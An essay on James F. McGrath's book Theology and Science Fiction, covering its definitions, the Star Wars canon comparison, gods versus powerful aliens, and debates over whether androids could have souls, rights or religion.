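# James F. McGrath's "Theology and Science Fiction" (2016) and its treatment of robots, souls and artificial intelligence

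## From a 2003 course to a 2016 book: McGrath's case for joining theology and science fiction

*Theology and Science Fiction* is a short introduction to how religious thought and science fiction bear on each other. James F. McGrath, who holds a chair in New Testament at Butler University in Indianapolis, published it in September 2016 with Cascade Books, an imprint of the American publisher Wipf and Stock. It has 113 pages, with six chapters of discussion and a seventh containing three of McGrath's own short stories. The book belongs to the Cascade Companions, a series that introduces nonspecialist readers to the Christian theological tradition. Wipf and Stock's description opens with the questions of how a god differs from a powerful alien and whether an android, a humanlike robot, could have a soul. According to the publisher, McGrath argues that such questions are best pursued by theology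 and science fiction "together as a collaborative effort".

McGrath (2016) recounts in the preface to *Theology and Science Fiction* that his doctoral work and early teaching dealt only with the New Testament and the Jewish setting of early Christianity. Butler University needed its staff to contribute to a core curriculum, and in 2003 he developed a course on religion and science fiction, at first for freshmen and later as an upper-level elective. In connection with the course, he wrote a conference paper on the film *The Matrix* and edited a collection, *Religion and Science Fiction* (2011). He complained in the collection's introduction that earlier writing on the topic had split along disciplinary lines, so the collection included anthropology and music as well as theology. It also contains his essay on artificial intelligence. The 2016 book was the first he wrote alone on the subject.

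McGrath's New Testament training may have more to do with his interest in science fiction than it seems. In *James McGrath on Religion in Science Fiction*, an early interview with the website TheoFantastique, he said that a number of biblical scholars have a side interest in the genre. He guessed that this is because they know how particular the biblical writers' picture of the world was, and how religious belief shifts when such pictures change.

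### The two terms, and a refusal

"Theology and Science Fiction" defines theology as "systematic thought about one's own beliefs" concerning the divine, spirituality or other religious matters. In the introduction, McGrath sets aside the more literal meaning, the study of God, because nobody can put God under a microscope. Many theologians would add that anything a human mind can grasp is not God. But that view presupposes a single God beyond all human concepts, and McGrath wants a definition that leaves room for other views of the divine. This breadth matters later in the book, because starting from a God no mind can grasp would have settled in advance whether a powerful alien could be a god.

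Why not "religion and science fiction", the title of the earlier collection? Religious studies mostly looks at religions from the outside, while a theologian speaks from inside one. McGrath advocates no single community's view, which makes the book look like religious studies. His answer is that nobody can do theology seriously today without taking account of neighbours who believe something else, so a comparative book can still be a theological one. That shows only that comparison does not disqualify the book. The better justification lies in its purpose. McGrath wants readers to reflect on their own beliefs, and at the end of the introduction he asks them which theological tradition has shaped them. (Jaime Wright, a reviewer whom McGrath quotes in *New Reviews of Theology and Science Fiction* (2018), still thought "religion" the more apt word.)

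McGrath defines science fiction by contrast with fantasy. Both genres have strange worlds, near-human inhabitants, monsters and weapons that work like magic, but science fiction has aliens where fantasy has elves, and laser rifles where fantasy has lightning spells. A science fiction writer need only assert that science could explain such things, and the explanation need not be plausible. McGrath admits that this leaves a blurry border, with superhero comics and James Bond's gadgets somewhere along it. He doesn't try to settle where it lies, because the uncontroversial examples would fill a much larger book.

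McGrath begins the introduction with a story. A light shines from heaven, and beings descend and carry a man into the sky. He learns there that good and evil powers are at war and that their meddling has set human history on course for a terrible end. He comes home, people scoff, and he writes a book. McGrath then asks whether this is a modern tale of alien abduction or an ancient apocalypse, the kind of Jewish or Christian writing in which a seer tours the heavens and learns secrets. It could be either. In the 2011 collection he had compared the television series *The X-Files* with the Ethiopic Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish work. Both have interbreeding between humans and celestial beings, advanced technology handed down from above, and a loner who warns that it will all end badly.

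After drawing the parallel, McGrath says the rest of the book will look instead at how stories explore theological ideas, and at how believers today discuss matters like life on other worlds. He calls noticing similarities the most superficial level of treatment. Many religious readers do this when they search popular films for "Christ figures", heroes whose suffering or return from death resembles that of Jesus, and use the stories to illustrate doctrine. The practice also risks distorting both the story and the religious framework that readers impose on it. McGrath's opening example supports his point, perhaps better than he intended. His summary fits both kinds of story because it leaves out everything on which they differ, such as who sent the celestial beings and whether anyone should worship the sender.

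### Barbour's four models

Ian Barbour, an American physicist and scholar of religion, sorted accounts of how science and religion relate into four models: conflict, independence, dialogue and integration. McGrath carries them over to theology and science fiction. The two may be enemies, or have nothing to do with each other, or have something to gain from talking, or ideally form a unified whole. Every one of these positions has had takers among novelists and theologians, he notes, but he does not think them equally good. His case against conflict and independence comes to this:

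1. Science fiction is literature that imagines humanity's future and the role of science in it.
2. Whoever holds that theology and science fiction inherently conflict must therefore hold that humanity has to choose between religion and science.
3. Some authors have portrayed such a choice, but portraying a future does not make it likely or preferable.
4. Whoever holds that theology and science fiction have nothing to say to each other implies that either religion or science has nothing useful to give to that future.
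5. So the two ought, at the very least, to be in conversation.

The first problem is in step 1. A few pages earlier, McGrath defined science fiction by its kind of explanation, without mentioning the future. *Star Wars* takes place long ago, and the time traveller in the British series *Doctor Who* visits the siege of Troy. If science fiction need not be about the future, step 2 does not follow, because a person can object to the genre for reasons unrelated to science. According to *Theology and Science Fiction (James McGrath)*, a review on Bob Cornwall's website, McGrath discusses religious writers who call science fiction satanic because it encourages interest in flying saucers, whose pilots they believe are demons.

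McGrath has a better reply to these writers than the one in the introduction. In an interview with TheoFantastique about the 2016 book, he observed that Christians who turn the Book of Revelation into a story of world conspiracy and strange disappearances are borrowing more from *The X-Files* than from ancient apocalyptic writing. The claim that UFOs are demons reverses the claim that the ancient gods were alien visitors. People who talk this way are not really opposed to science fiction, even if they think they are.

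Step 4 faces a well-known objection. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held that science and religion are "non-overlapping magisteria", each valid in its own domain, so that keeping them apart insults neither. McGrath answers that an author who finds one of them superfluous to a story still suggests that a major part of human life has no place in the imagined future. But leaving religion out often implies no such judgment. A story about an accident in a lunar mine may omit it because the plot has no use for it. McGrath's answer is stronger when an author imagines a whole society. As he noted in *Future Faith* (2014), an essay for the magazine *Phi Kappa Phi Forum*, the starships of *Star Trek* have no chaplains, and in a world described at such length, their absence does look like a prediction that religion will have no place.

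McGrath then argues that theology and science fiction should ideally go beyond conversation to integration. Religious thinkers would draw on insights from science fiction, and storytellers would draw on both science and theology when they picture humanity's place in the cosmos. As evidence, he says that theological themes are at the core of the most interesting and engaging science fiction from its beginnings to the present. He adds that this requires understanding theology as "asking questions and exploring mysteries" about existence, transcendence and meaning, and not as a narrow sectarian enterprise.

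This does not establish that integration is best. McGrath doesn't compare the admired stories with any others, and a reader who likes theology will tend to find theological stories engaging. The proviso weakens the argument further, because nearly every ambitious novel raises questions about existence and meaning. It is also much looser than his own definition, which required systematic thought. Most importantly, the conflict model would also lead us to expect theological content, since a novelist who wants to discredit belief in God has to write about God. The evidence does count against independence, but it supports only dialogue, not integration. In the interview he was less ambitious, hoping that the two traditions might be "at least interesting conversation partners, and at best collaborators". To support integration, he would need cases in which a story makes a theological question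 clearer or theology makes a story better.

Readers can look for such cases in the later chapters. The chapter titles loosely follow Barbour's models. Two contain "against" and another contains "dialogue and synthesis", but no chapter is devoted to his independence model. The titles below are McGrath's, and the descriptions of chapters two to seven follow the review on Cornwall's site.

| Chapter | Pages | Matter |
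|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–10 | Definitions and models |
| 2. Space Can(n)ons and Scriptural Canons | 11–24 | Who decides which stories count |
| 3. Science Fiction against Theology and as Theology | 25–50 | Gods who turn out to be aliens; creation, salvation, time travel |
| 4. Theology against Science Fiction and as Science Fiction | 51–66 | Religious attacks on the genre; faith in science-fictional terms |
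| 5. Theology and Science Fiction at the Intersection with Philosophy and Ethics | 67–79 | Souls of artificial minds and clones, very long lives, the environment |
| 6. Science Fiction and Theology in Dialogue and Synthesis | 80–92 | What each can learn from the other; how to treat the alien |
| 7. Three Theological Science Fiction Short Stories | 93–108 | McGrath's own fiction |

### Who decides a canon?

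A canon is the set of texts or stories that a community accepts as authoritative. Christians have long disputed whether God or the church settled the canon of scripture. According to the reviewer, McGrath compares that dispute in chapter two to the question of whether George Lucas, who created *Star Wars*, or Disney, which now owns it, decides what belongs to the saga.

The people who ran *Star Wars* had made the comparison themselves. *Canonizing Star Wars* (2022), on Brandon W. Hawk's website, traces the first official definition to 1994, when two Lucasfilm employees wrote of "'Gospel,' or canon as we refer to it" and included the screenplays, films, radio dramas and novelizations. In 2008 Lucas described three pillars of the saga: himself as the father, the president of Lucas Licensing as the son, and the fans as the holy ghost. Disney bought the company in 2012 and kept as canon only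 the material that Lucas had created. Everything else became "legends", and many fans were aghast, Religion News Service reported.

McGrath had tried out his own comparison in November 2015, in a paper for the Society of Biblical Literature that he announced on his Patheos blog as *Nerd Fundamentalism at #AARSBL15*. His blog report on the session, *Metacriticism of Biblical Scholarship* (2015), makes the main point that people can agree on which works are canonical and still disagree about the details. Scribes altered canonical books, and the biblical books of Chronicles present a different David from the one in the books of Samuel. Lucas similarly altered the original films in the "special editions". Both revisions flatter a hero, since Chronicles omits David's adultery with Bathsheba and the smuggler Han Solo no longer shoots first in the revised *Star Wars*. But Jews and Christians kept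 Samuel alongside Chronicles, whereas Lucas wanted the new versions to replace the old ones, which some fans refused to accept. *The Holy Trilogy*, another of McGrath's posts, describes fans for whom the first three films are sacrosanct, and others who regard rejection of the later prequels as blasphemy against "Emperor Lucas".

*Doctor Who* is a different comparison, because many writers have added to it since 1963 and none has had Lucas's standing. McGrath attributes the inconsistencies in both franchises to changes of author, changes in special effects and simple forgetting. In another Patheos post, he argued that a canon can be diverse and still reflect a common tradition, and he sees real continuity of this kind between Paul and the prophets of ancient Israel.

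*Star Wars* is useful to a theologian because it shows the difference between owning a story and having its canon accepted. Disney can issue a ruling, but the ruling makes a canon, in the sense given above, only if the community accepts it. Nobody holds the copyright in Isaiah, so the canon of scripture has to depend more on acceptance, or else on God, and the comparison cannot settle which. Fans do not think that the events of *Star Wars* took place, and few would say that their salvation depends on what is canon.

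### What separates a god from a powerful alien?

In a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, the starship's crew meets the Greek god Apollo, who demands their worship. He is one of a group of aliens who visited Earth some 5,000 years earlier and gave rise to the Greek myths. Captain Kirk concludes that Apollo is no god, though people may once have mistaken him for one. In the series *Stargate SG-1*, the warrior Teal'c rejects Apophis, one of a race of such beings called the Goa'uld, as a false god. McGrath says in the interview about the book that these scenes, which viewers often take as attacks on religion, show Kirk and Teal'c doing theology, because nobody can call a being a false god without some idea of what a true one would be.

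He is right about that, and it is surprisingly hard to say what makes a being a god. If power is enough, then Q, a being in *Star Trek* who far surpasses humans in intellect and power, is a god, and so are the Goa'uld, at least to the people they rule. An ancient Greek would have had little reason to object, since the Greek gods were powerful without being all-powerful. The Apollo of the episode is the being the Greeks worshipped, so they were correct by their own concept of a god. Kirk can deny that Apollo is a god only by using a stricter concept.

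A stricter concept might require that a god exist independently of the universe. *Future Faith* uses the term "natural gods" for beings who belong to the universe but have become godlike, and who therefore fail this test. The requirement excludes Q and Apollo, along with most of the gods humans have worshipped. George Zebrowski's novel *Macrolife* (1979), which McGrath discusses in the same essay, complicates this requirement. In the novel, a collective intelligence outlives the collapse of our universe and says "Let there be light" as the next one begins. McGrath takes Zebrowski to be hinting that the God of a universe might be an intelligence left over from an earlier one. Such a being would be independent of the new universe but would still have a history and ancestors.

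The test might instead be moral. In *A God Needs Compassion, but Not a Starship* (2016), a chapter on *Star Trek*, McGrath considers compassion as the defining attribute of a god and finds a similar humanist theology in the series. This test excludes the Goa'uld, however strong they are. It also includes human beings, since on this view humanity can be divine, even in the present. Most Christians would object to that, and would have to explain what a god needs besides compassion.

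McGrath argues from the episode with Apollo that someone who accepts that powerful beings came from the skies, but denies that they were gods, has taken a theological position. Atheists and Christians may agree on it more than either would like. This is the best evidence for his case, better than the appeal to admired stories. The fiction makes readers distinguish between power, independence and goodness, which believers seldom have to do because the God of monotheism has all three.

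McGrath's own definition of science fiction limits what the genre can show about gods. If strange beings in these stories have a scientific explanation, a god who appears in one will nearly always prove to be an alien. The novelist Ada Palmer, whom McGrath quotes in his 2018 post, describes how hard it is to persuade this audience that a miracle is a miracle. Many viewers of *Battlestar Galactica* were well past the line "I see angels" before they realized that the writers meant actual angels. In the 2011 collection, McGrath had already noted an exception in the later series *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, which leaves some apparently supernatural events without any scientific explanation. Still, Kirk's verdict on Apollo owes a good deal to the conventions of the genre and should not count as evidence about real gods.

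### Stories as thought experiments

The stories can test a concept. Philosophers call an imagined case that does this a thought experiment. One supposes that the case is real, asks what a belief or definition implies about it, and sees whether one can accept the result. In the introduction McGrath writes only of exploring theological ideas, but he uses the term "thought experiment" elsewhere. He told TheoFantastique in the early interview that science fiction "provides for great thought experiments", and in *Future Faith* he applied the term to stories of time travel.

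His example there is a journey back to the tomb of Jesus. The travellers might see angels roll away the stone, or the first visitors might mistake them for angels, making them the source of the story they came to check. McGrath asks what would happen to faith in either case. If faith is the belief that certain events took place, then seeing them would either prove it or undermine it by turning faith into sight. The theologian Paul Tillich instead defined faith as ultimate concern, the thing on which a life centres. On that definition, a traveller who came home and abandoned every commitment would have learned that their ultimate concern had been a set of beliefs about the past and not God, which Tillich would have called idolatry. The example leaves open what happened at the tomb, but it separates two notions of faith that are hard to tell apart in ordinary religious life.

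The same procedure works with the biblical texts on the treatment of foreigners. In Butler University's article *Professor McGrath Finds the Intersection of Theology and Science Fiction*, McGrath said he wanted to see what happens when one applies them to aliens from space. Readers who think the duty to welcome strangers applies only to humans then have to explain why.

A novelist chooses how a thought experiment ends and can make the ending moving, a weakness that a philosopher's bare example has to a lesser degree. McGrath's remark against the conflict model, that portraying a future does not make it likely, also applies to hopeful and devout stories, including the three in chapter seven. According to the reviewer on Cornwall's site, one involves Jesus and time travel, and another a first meeting with a species that may already have embraced part of Jesus' message. The reviewer found the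 stories incomplete but intriguing as points of departure. They are the part of the book closest to the integration McGrath argues for. He wrote one of them especially for the book, and told TheoFantastique that writing science fiction can be a way to explore or express one's own faith.

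## Could a robot have a soul or rights? The 2011 essay and the 2016 chapter

McGrath discussed artificial minds at length in "Robots, Rights, and Religion", the sixth chapter of his 2011 collection. He starts by observing that artificial intelligence was the one area where science fiction had not quickly become fact, which was a fair claim in 2011. He then cites the physicist Amit Goswami, who joked in 1993 that if anyone built a genuinely intelligent, personal machine, society would need an "Organization for the Equality of Human and Artificial Intelligence". McGrath thinks the joke may come true. If people make machines that "think, feel, and/or become self aware", they will have to ask about the machines' rights as persons. He wants them to ask early, with the help of science fiction, because people usually wait until a technology arrives and then rush to respond.

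The "and/or" covers very different cases. A mouse feels, but few would call it a person. A program that plans a delivery route does something like thinking and perhaps feels nothing. McGrath's premise requires only that any one of these abilities would raise the question of rights, and it leaves open which of them would settle that question.

### Telling a person from a simulation

The essay asks whether an artificial intelligence could ever count as a person or would always remain a simulation of one, according to Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?*, a short article that brought the essay to a wider audience. A simulation in this sense behaves as a person would but has no experiences. If an android complains of pain, more conversation with it cannot settle whether it feels any, because a perfect simulation would, by definition, pass any test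 of behaviour.

The best-known fictional treatment is "The Measure of a Man", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* whose plot is recounted in Catholic Stand's *The Theology of Science-Fiction*. A court must decide whether the android officer Data, as a "sentient being", may refuse to let Starfleet take him apart for study. Commander Riker, the reluctant prosecutor, switches Data off to show that he is a machine. Captain Picard replies that nobody can be certain of another human being's consciousness either, except from outward behaviour. On whether Data has a soul, the judge says, "I don't know that he has. I don't know that I have." She finds that he is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he may choose for himself.

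Riker's demonstration proves little, since an anaesthetist could make Riker unconscious too. Picard's reply is better, but it overstates the similarity between judging whether a human is conscious and judging whether Data is. People have more than behaviour to go on when they judge another human, who has the same kind of brain, was born the same way and learned to talk about pain by getting hurt. Data has a different kind of brain, and his designer built him in human likeness, so that design could explain anything he says about himself even if he is not conscious. The judge rules only that the court knows too little to let someone dismantle Data. She does not find that he is conscious, so her ruling does not depend on Picard's comparison being right.

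### Churches, believers and the literal android

McGrath does not expect religions to agree on an answer. He writes that some denominations would see no reason to welcome androids, while others would extend their "already-existing emphasis on inclusiveness" to artificial people, as they have done for every conceivable category of human. The forecast is convincing, but it would be weaker as an argument for welcoming androids. The people whom churches once wrongly shut out were plainly human, whereas it is unclear whether an android would be a person at all.

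McGrath also imagines religious groups paying for the mass production of androids with a built-in leaning towards their own practices, so that a faith could claim the "most adherents". McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, predicts a more ordinary origin for religious robots. Parents will create a market for them because they will have robots look after their children and will want those robots to teach right and wrong as the family's religion does. McBride considers whether such robots would really be religious under a minimalist and a maximalist definition. The minimalist definition requires only a family resemblance among features that people consider religious, so a robot that prays and teaches scripture might meet it without any inner life.

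Even if a census counted McGrath's androids, a theologian would ask whether belief installed by a manufacturer is faith. Parents instil beliefs too, but a child can grow up and leave the religion. An android that could not leave would be reciting a creed without holding it. If it could leave, the denomination that paid for it would risk losing its investment.

Gizmodo took its headline from a passage about scripture. McGrath briefly considers whether "super-logical and ultra-literal androids" might serve fundamentalism, which he calls extremely unlikely. He thinks no fundamentalists take the whole Bible literally and consistently, though they say they do. A very literal android would discover how selective they are and reject their position. It might then enforce every detail of biblical law, which he says should worry us.

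This android rejects fundamentalists because they are not literal enough, which is little comfort. A better reason not to worry, which McGrath does not give in the passage, is that nobody can carry out every biblical law exactly as written, so the android would have to interpret them. Exodus forbids boiling the Passover lamb, while Deuteronomy uses the ordinary Hebrew verb for boiling when it commands the Israelites to cook it. Most of the laws also address Israel, so a reader who cared about every word should conclude that they do not bind most Christians today. McGrath suggests that symbolic thinking "might prove to be indispensable" to religious belief, since theologians have long expressed doctrines through symbols and metaphors. If so, the ultra-literal android could enforce the law without being able to share the religion.

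The literal android also fits poorly with another point McGrath wanted the essay to convey, that the scariest thing about artificial intelligences is that they will resemble us in all our shortcomings. He restated that point in *Chappie* (2015), a Patheos post about the film of that name. The android is frightening for the opposite reason, since if it had our shortcomings, it would read the Bible as selectively as the fundamentalists do.

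The second part of the essay speculates about android Christianity, Buddhism and atheism. Apart from what McGrath predicts, the traditions themselves raise different questions about an android. A Christian church would have to decide whether to baptise it, and so whether Christ could save that kind of being. Buddhism teaches that nobody has a permanent self, so lacking one would not set an android apart, and a Buddhist would be more likely to ask whether it craves and suffers. An android might not become an atheist even if it could meet the engineer who made it. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station reasons logically from false premises. It finds it absurd that creatures as feeble as its two human supervisors could have built it, and worships the station's energy converter instead.

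### What chapter five covers

In the introduction to the 2016 book, McGrath mentions that traditional religions now discuss whether machines "deserve rights or could even have a 'soul'". Chapter five discusses such questions. Two reviewers list the chapter's topics but not McGrath's answers, so their summaries do not show whether he still held his 2011 views.

According to *Theology and Science Fiction (James McGrath)*, the review on Cornwall's site, the chapter discusses whether an artificial intelligence or a clone might have a soul, and whether the soul travels with a passenger in the *Star Trek* transporter. It also covers the afterlife and indefinitely long lifespans. The second reviewer, who found the chapter too general, also lists the Golden Rule and digital immortality (the survival of a mind as software) among its topics.

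A clone has the same genes as another person, as an identical twin does, so anyone who grants that each twin has a soul has no good reason to deny one to a clone. The difficulty with endless life is partly a matter of wording, because the eternal life Christians hope for is a life with God, and a person could live for a million years without it.

The Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would wish to be treated, is harder to apply. It assumes that we know who counts as "others", and whether the android counts is in dispute. Even if it does, its wishes may differ from ours. For example, an android might not mind being switched off every night, though a human would hate it.

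### The transporter as a thought experiment

The transporter takes a body apart atom by atom and reassembles it somewhere else. Highbrow's *Star Trek*, a lesson from an online course, asks whether the Spock who appears on the planet is numerically identical to the Spock who stepped in, meaning the same person rather than an exact copy. If he is not, the machine kills its passengers and makes copies. According to the reviewer, McGrath asks whether the soul goes along. The reasoning that follows is a reconstruction, not McGrath's own.

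Whether a robot could have a soul depends on what a soul is. Plato and Descartes thought it was an immaterial thing joined to a body. Thomas Aquinas thought it was the form of the body, which makes the body's matter a living human being, though he held that it survives death. The physicist and priest John Polkinghorne suggested that it is the pattern carried by the body's matter, which God can remember and embody again. Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self. One *Star Trek* episode, in which a transporter accident leaves two Rikers with the same memories up to that moment, helps to distinguish these views.

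| What the soul is | The passenger who arrives | Two Rikers | An android |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immaterial thing joined to a body | The same person only if the soul moves to the new body | At most one has the original soul | Has a soul only if it receives one from outside |
| The form of a living human body | A living human, so has a soul; the same person only if it is the same soul | Two living humans, so two souls | Has no human soul, since it has no living human body |
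| A pattern | The same person | Equal claims to be the original | Has a soul if its pattern is of the right kind |
| There is no lasting self | A continuation of the passenger | Two continuations | Lacks nothing that humans have in this respect |

On the first view, nobody could find out whether the soul had arrived. Asking the passenger would not help, because a copy with the same memories would also say that the journey went well. The two Rikers are most awkward for the pattern view, because each has the whole pattern, yet they go on to lead separate lives and so cannot both be the one man who stepped in. Polkinghorne could reply that God would embody a pattern only once, but then being the same person would depend on God's choice as well as the pattern.

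The Catholic apologist Jimmy Akin points out that the physicist Lawrence Krauss, in *The Physics of Star Trek*, was interested in what the transporter implies about whether the soul exists. The transporter can show what a belief about the soul implies, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. One might argue that if a machine that handles only atoms delivers a complete person, then a person consists only of atoms. But the passengers arrive complete because the scriptwriters decided that they should.

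The table also shows that a person may trust the transporter and still deny the android a soul. The transporter interrupts a life but rebuilds the passenger in flesh. Digital immortality changes the material and tries to keep the pattern, while the android has new material and no earlier person to continue. Somebody who thinks a soul requires a living human body can therefore accept the transporter, reject digital immortality and deny the android a soul. But anyone who trusts the transporter because only the pattern matters cannot object to the android merely because it is made of metal.

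Norman Spinrad's novel *Deus X*, which Catholic Stand summarises, applies this to digital immortality. Father de Leone argues that a copied mind has no true self-awareness and that copying dooms the real soul. The pope has him copied at his death so that the copy can argue against its own existence. The copy changes its mind, which Catholic Stand takes to show that it has free will and is therefore a real soul. But changing its mind is not enough to show free will. A chess program also revises its judgment of a position when it looks further ahead, and few would credit it with free will. If the copy had kept insisting that it was not conscious, its statements would have been just as hard to interpret.

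### Akin's toaster and Turing's elephant

Akin himself rejects this. In 2006 a forecast commissioned by the British government suggested that sentient machines might one day have rights. Akin answers in *Scientists Should Leave Moral Theology To The Moral Theologians* that Data is a machine, "a toaster" with advanced algorithms but "no rational soul", and so has no rights. In Catholic teaching the rational soul gives human beings intellect and will, and God creates each one directly. Akin also argues that no robot is likely to be conscious. A machine may imitate a conscious being, as a reflection in a mirror does, but it lacks "the proper substrate". He suspects that "conscious robot" is a contradiction like "square circle".

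These are two separate arguments, and the second does not support the first. One of Akin's readers pointed out that basing rights on consciousness would also deny them to the unborn and to Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose feeding tube was the subject of a national dispute. Catholics hold that such people have rational souls whether or not they are conscious. But if a being can have a soul without consciousness, a machine's lack of consciousness does not show that it lacks a soul. To show that, Akin would need to know that God has not given it one.

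Alan Turing discussed this point in 1950 when he considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. In a passage that Catholic Stand quotes, he replied that this implies "a serious restriction of the omnipotence of the Almighty". Turing accepted that God cannot make one equal two, but argued that he could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably one with a brain good enough to serve it. He said the same of machines, whose builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children, and would only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

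Turing's answer works against anyone who says that God could not give a machine a soul. Turing allowed that God cannot make one equal two, and Akin might say that a conscious robot, like a square circle, is impossible in the same way. But Akin says only that this is "quite likely", and having the wrong substrate is not a contradiction. Some Christians have a stronger reply, which is that Turing mistook Descartes's view of the soul for the Christian one. If the soul is the form of a living body, God does not attach it to an object that already exists. An elephant with a rational soul would be a new kind of rational animal, and a machine would first have to be a living thing. This view makes it harder to argue that an android could have a soul, but does not rule it out. Turing shows only that a machine could have a soul and gives no reason to think that any machine does.

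Another of Akin's readers suggested that a machine whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's might have a soul from God, might be possessed by a demon, or might be a very elaborate version of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. If we can't tell which, he asked, shouldn't we give it the benefit of the doubt? He compared those who refuse to slaveholders. Others fairly protested that this put slaves on the same level as machines, but their protest doesn't answer his question.

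Akin's practical answer is that society will not, in the foreseeable future, grant legal rights to things it can mass-produce, because the cost would be enormous. The forecast had mentioned income support, housing and even "robo-healthcare". In the *Star Trek* trial, Picard uses mass production to argue the opposite. If Starfleet owns Data, he says, it may one day own thousands like him, a race of slaves. The harm from wrongly granting or wrongly denying rights grows with the number of machines, so mass production by itself favours neither side.

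It is also not always clear what the benefit of the doubt requires. In Jack McDevitt's story "Gus", which Catholic Stand retells, a seminary owns Gus, a computer simulation of Saint Augustine. The faculty dislike his opinions and plan to put him into storage. Gus asks the rector, Monsignor Chesley, to absolve him of his sins and then destroy him. Absolving Gus is a mercy if he has a soul and a sacrilege if he doesn't, while destroying him is a killing if he has a soul and harms nobody if he doesn't. Treating Gus as a possible person is therefore a reason to absolve him but also a reason not to destroy him. Chesley absolves him, smashes the disk and buries it in consecrated ground.

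Pollock (2017) takes a middle position in *Can robots become human?*, a guest article for the religious think tank Theos. She thinks that robots might become conscious, or seem to, and that we would then have a duty of care towards them, if only to preserve our own humanity. But she sees no reason why this should make them persons. An advantage of her view is that we can decide how to treat robots without first solving the problem of simulation. However, a duty that rests on our own humanity gives the robot no claim of its own, and if a robot really does feel pain, that pain is the main reason not to hurt it.

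Reiss (2023), in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, asks what would have to be true for robots never to become persons. The question is useful because "it is only a machine" can sound as if it involves no theory. Akin's denial depends on two substantial claims, that consciousness requires a particular kind of material and that God gives no machine a rational soul. He defends the first only by comparison with mirrors and videotape and offers no defense of the second.

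### Would robots be religious?

The following year *Zygon* published opposing views on whether robots would want religion. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, argues that religion will be relevant, and perhaps of primary importance, when people decide whether a machine has reached general intelligence. He expects robots that equal humans to take an interest in religion, both human and nonhuman, because religious communities, practices and beliefs matter to human lives. He says that rejecting robot religion is more in keeping with oppressive colonial regimes than with open inquiry.

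Dorobantu (2024), in *Could Robots Become Religious?*, approaches the question from theology, evolution and cognition, and expects artificial intelligence to be too unlike us to develop anything like human religion. Scholars have traced religious belief to humans' readiness to suspect an unseen agent behind a noise, their years of dependence on parents, and their knowledge that they will die. An evolutionary case for Dorobantu's view might argue that a robot with no childhood and a backup copy might lack all three.

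Geraci and Dorobantu disagree less than it seems, because Geraci's claim is only about robots that equal humans. If being equal includes having human concerns, an interest in religion follows almost by definition. Dorobantu doubts that machines will have those concerns, since a robot might match humans in every ability and share none of their worries. Even a robot that did share them might not be religious, as many humans have no interest in religion. One difficulty for Dorobantu's view is that a machine that learned from human writing could pick up religious ideas without having evolved to need them, much as it could pick up our prejudices. McGrath expects artificial minds to share our shortcomings, which puts him nearer to Geraci.

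Geraci's comparison with colonialism has the same weakness as the comparison with slavery. Colonial officials denied that people had a religion when they plainly did, whereas nobody yet knows whether a robot could have one. He is right, though, to be wary of self-serving denials, because owners who would lose valuable property if robots were persons are poor judges of the question.

Clocksin's *Religion and the Android*, also published in *Zygon*, avoids part of the problem of simulation. His androids would not be designed to imitate humans, so imitation is a less likely explanation of what they say about themselves. They would make their own claim to a nonhuman personhood through many kinds of relationships over long periods, and might need a form of religious reasoning as they did so. On this account, a manufacturer could not install personhood, and McGrath's mass-produced believers would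 not be persons when first made, even if they professed a religion.

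## How reviewers judged the book, 2016 to 2019

Reviewers liked the book, and most of them wanted more of it. Paul Fayter, a retired pastor and historian of science who taught in Toronto for thirty years, wrote the fullest review. It appeared in March 2018 in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, the journal of an American society of Christians in the sciences. The next month, McGrath quoted on Patheos from Fayter's review and from one in *The Expository Times* by Jaime Wright of the University of Edinburgh. *Theology and Science Fiction by James M. McGrath (review)* (Seed, 2019) appeared in the journal *Christianity and Literature*. Three bloggers, Bob Cornwall, J. W. Wartick and Matt Hlinak, also reviewed the book.

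Fayter recommended the book as a "brief, sound, interesting introduction". His favourite chapter was the sixth, on what theology and science fiction can learn from each other. He considered its call to treat the alien with hospitality, justice and humility biblical, and timely given the global refugee crisis. Cornwall, in *Theology and Science Fiction (James McGrath)*, preferred the chapter on canons and thought it alone was worth the price of the book. Wartick, in *Book Review*, found the book "a worthy, exciting read", suggested it as a textbook, and disclosed that the publisher had supplied a free copy without asking for any particular verdict. Journals also get free copies and seldom mention it, so the disclosure is no reason to trust Wartick less than the others.

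The four endorsements that Wipf and Stock printed on the cover deserve less weight, because publishers print only the ones that help to sell a book. C. K. Robertson, an Episcopal priest who had edited a collection that McGrath agreed to write for, calls the book thought-provoking and accessible. Douglas Cowan, whose study McGrath cites for his claim about theological themes in the best science fiction, says that few people interested in the subject should miss it. David Wilkinson of Durham University knows of "no better commentator" than a serious biblical scholar who is also a fan, a description that would fit Fayter too. The novelist Paul Levinson calls the book provocative and erudite. Fayter thinks McGrath should have included Levinson's novel *Borrowed Tides*, which Fayter believes has the first Passover seder in space.

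### The missing books

Fayter counted 83 items in McGrath's bibliography and named about thirty more that he would have liked to see. Several are sequels. McGrath lists C. S. Lewis's *Out of the Silent Planet* without the rest of the trilogy, and Mary Doria Russell's *The Sparrow* without *Children of God*. Leaving out sequels hardly matters in an introduction, since anyone who enjoys the first volume will find the next one.

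The absence of Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), which Fayter found "shocking", is a greater loss. Stapledon's narrator travels through the cosmos as a disembodied mind and glimpses its creator, who makes one universe after another and contemplates them with little sympathy for the creatures inside. The Star Maker has a god's power and independence from our universe, but not compassion. No alien in *Star Trek* separates these attributes so clearly, and McGrath needed such a case for his question about what makes a being divine.

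Fayter also regretted that McGrath left out *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), by the Catholic writer Walter M. Miller. In this novel, monks preserve scientific texts through a dark age after a nuclear war, and the civilisation that recovers the knowledge builds the bombs again. The novel would have supported McGrath's argument well, because the church and science depend on each other in Miller's future, and the story makes the theological question of whether human beings can be trusted with knowledge much more interesting than it would be in the abstract.

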